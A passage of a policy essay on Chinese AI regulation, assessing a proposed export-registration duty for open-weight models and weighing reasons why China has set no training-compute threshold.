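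The registration duty could still close part of a gap in China's AI rules. The imaginary Hangzhou company, whose model could hack networks and guide work with viruses, had no clear duty to tell the CAC before publishing the model's weights. If the model contained a technology on the proposed list, the company would have to register with the Ministry of Commerce before publishing them. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports, citing an account affiliated with state television, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

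But the effect on safety would probably be small. The planned rules give open-source releases an automatic licence, which the ministry says will let companies export almost as soon as they report. The draft also excludes technology already in the public domain, so the ministry could not control copies after publication. An official who wanted to stop a release would have to act in the short time between the report and publication, using a form that contains more information about the deal than about the danger.

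### Why China has no compute threshold

Chinese officials don't appear to have explained why they haven't set a compute threshold. Chip shortages, efficient models and a preference for regulating applications are all plausible reasons. The facts behind each are well documented, but their influence on the rules is mostly inferred.

Chinese AI companies are short of chips. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, and expects this to stretch to twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Officials may see little point in a threshold that few domestic models would reach, or may not want to attach duties to computing power when companies already struggle to get it. A reporting duty would also create records of which chips Chinese companies use and where, and American officials would be very interested in those records.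 There is no direct evidence that any of this influenced the CAC or TC260.

Chinese developers' efficiency is also well documented. BOFIT counts four Chinese models among the five best open-weight ones. DeepSeek-V3, the model that made DeepSeek famous, used far less compute than the EU threshold of 10^25, so China would have missed it by copying that figure. A Chinese threshold would need to be nearer 10^24, which would also cover many less capable models built with older methods. That is a good reason to choose another measure, but the claim that officials reasoned this way is again an inference.

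Of the possible explanations, a preference for regulating applications has the most support in the documents. The binding rules start from services for the public, and the draft grading standard starts from an application's setting and task. Training compute measures how a developer trained a model, so it fits neither approach. But this preference can't be the whole explanation, because TC260 was willing to consider a threshold for computing capacity in 2024.

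Chinese officials are also willing to use numbers. The companion measures include thresholds based on the number of users, and the Ministry of Commerce says that most of the technologies on its proposed export list have specific technical indicators. If officials can define an AI technology precisely enough to control its export, they could also write domestic rules that require developers to test models above a set figure.
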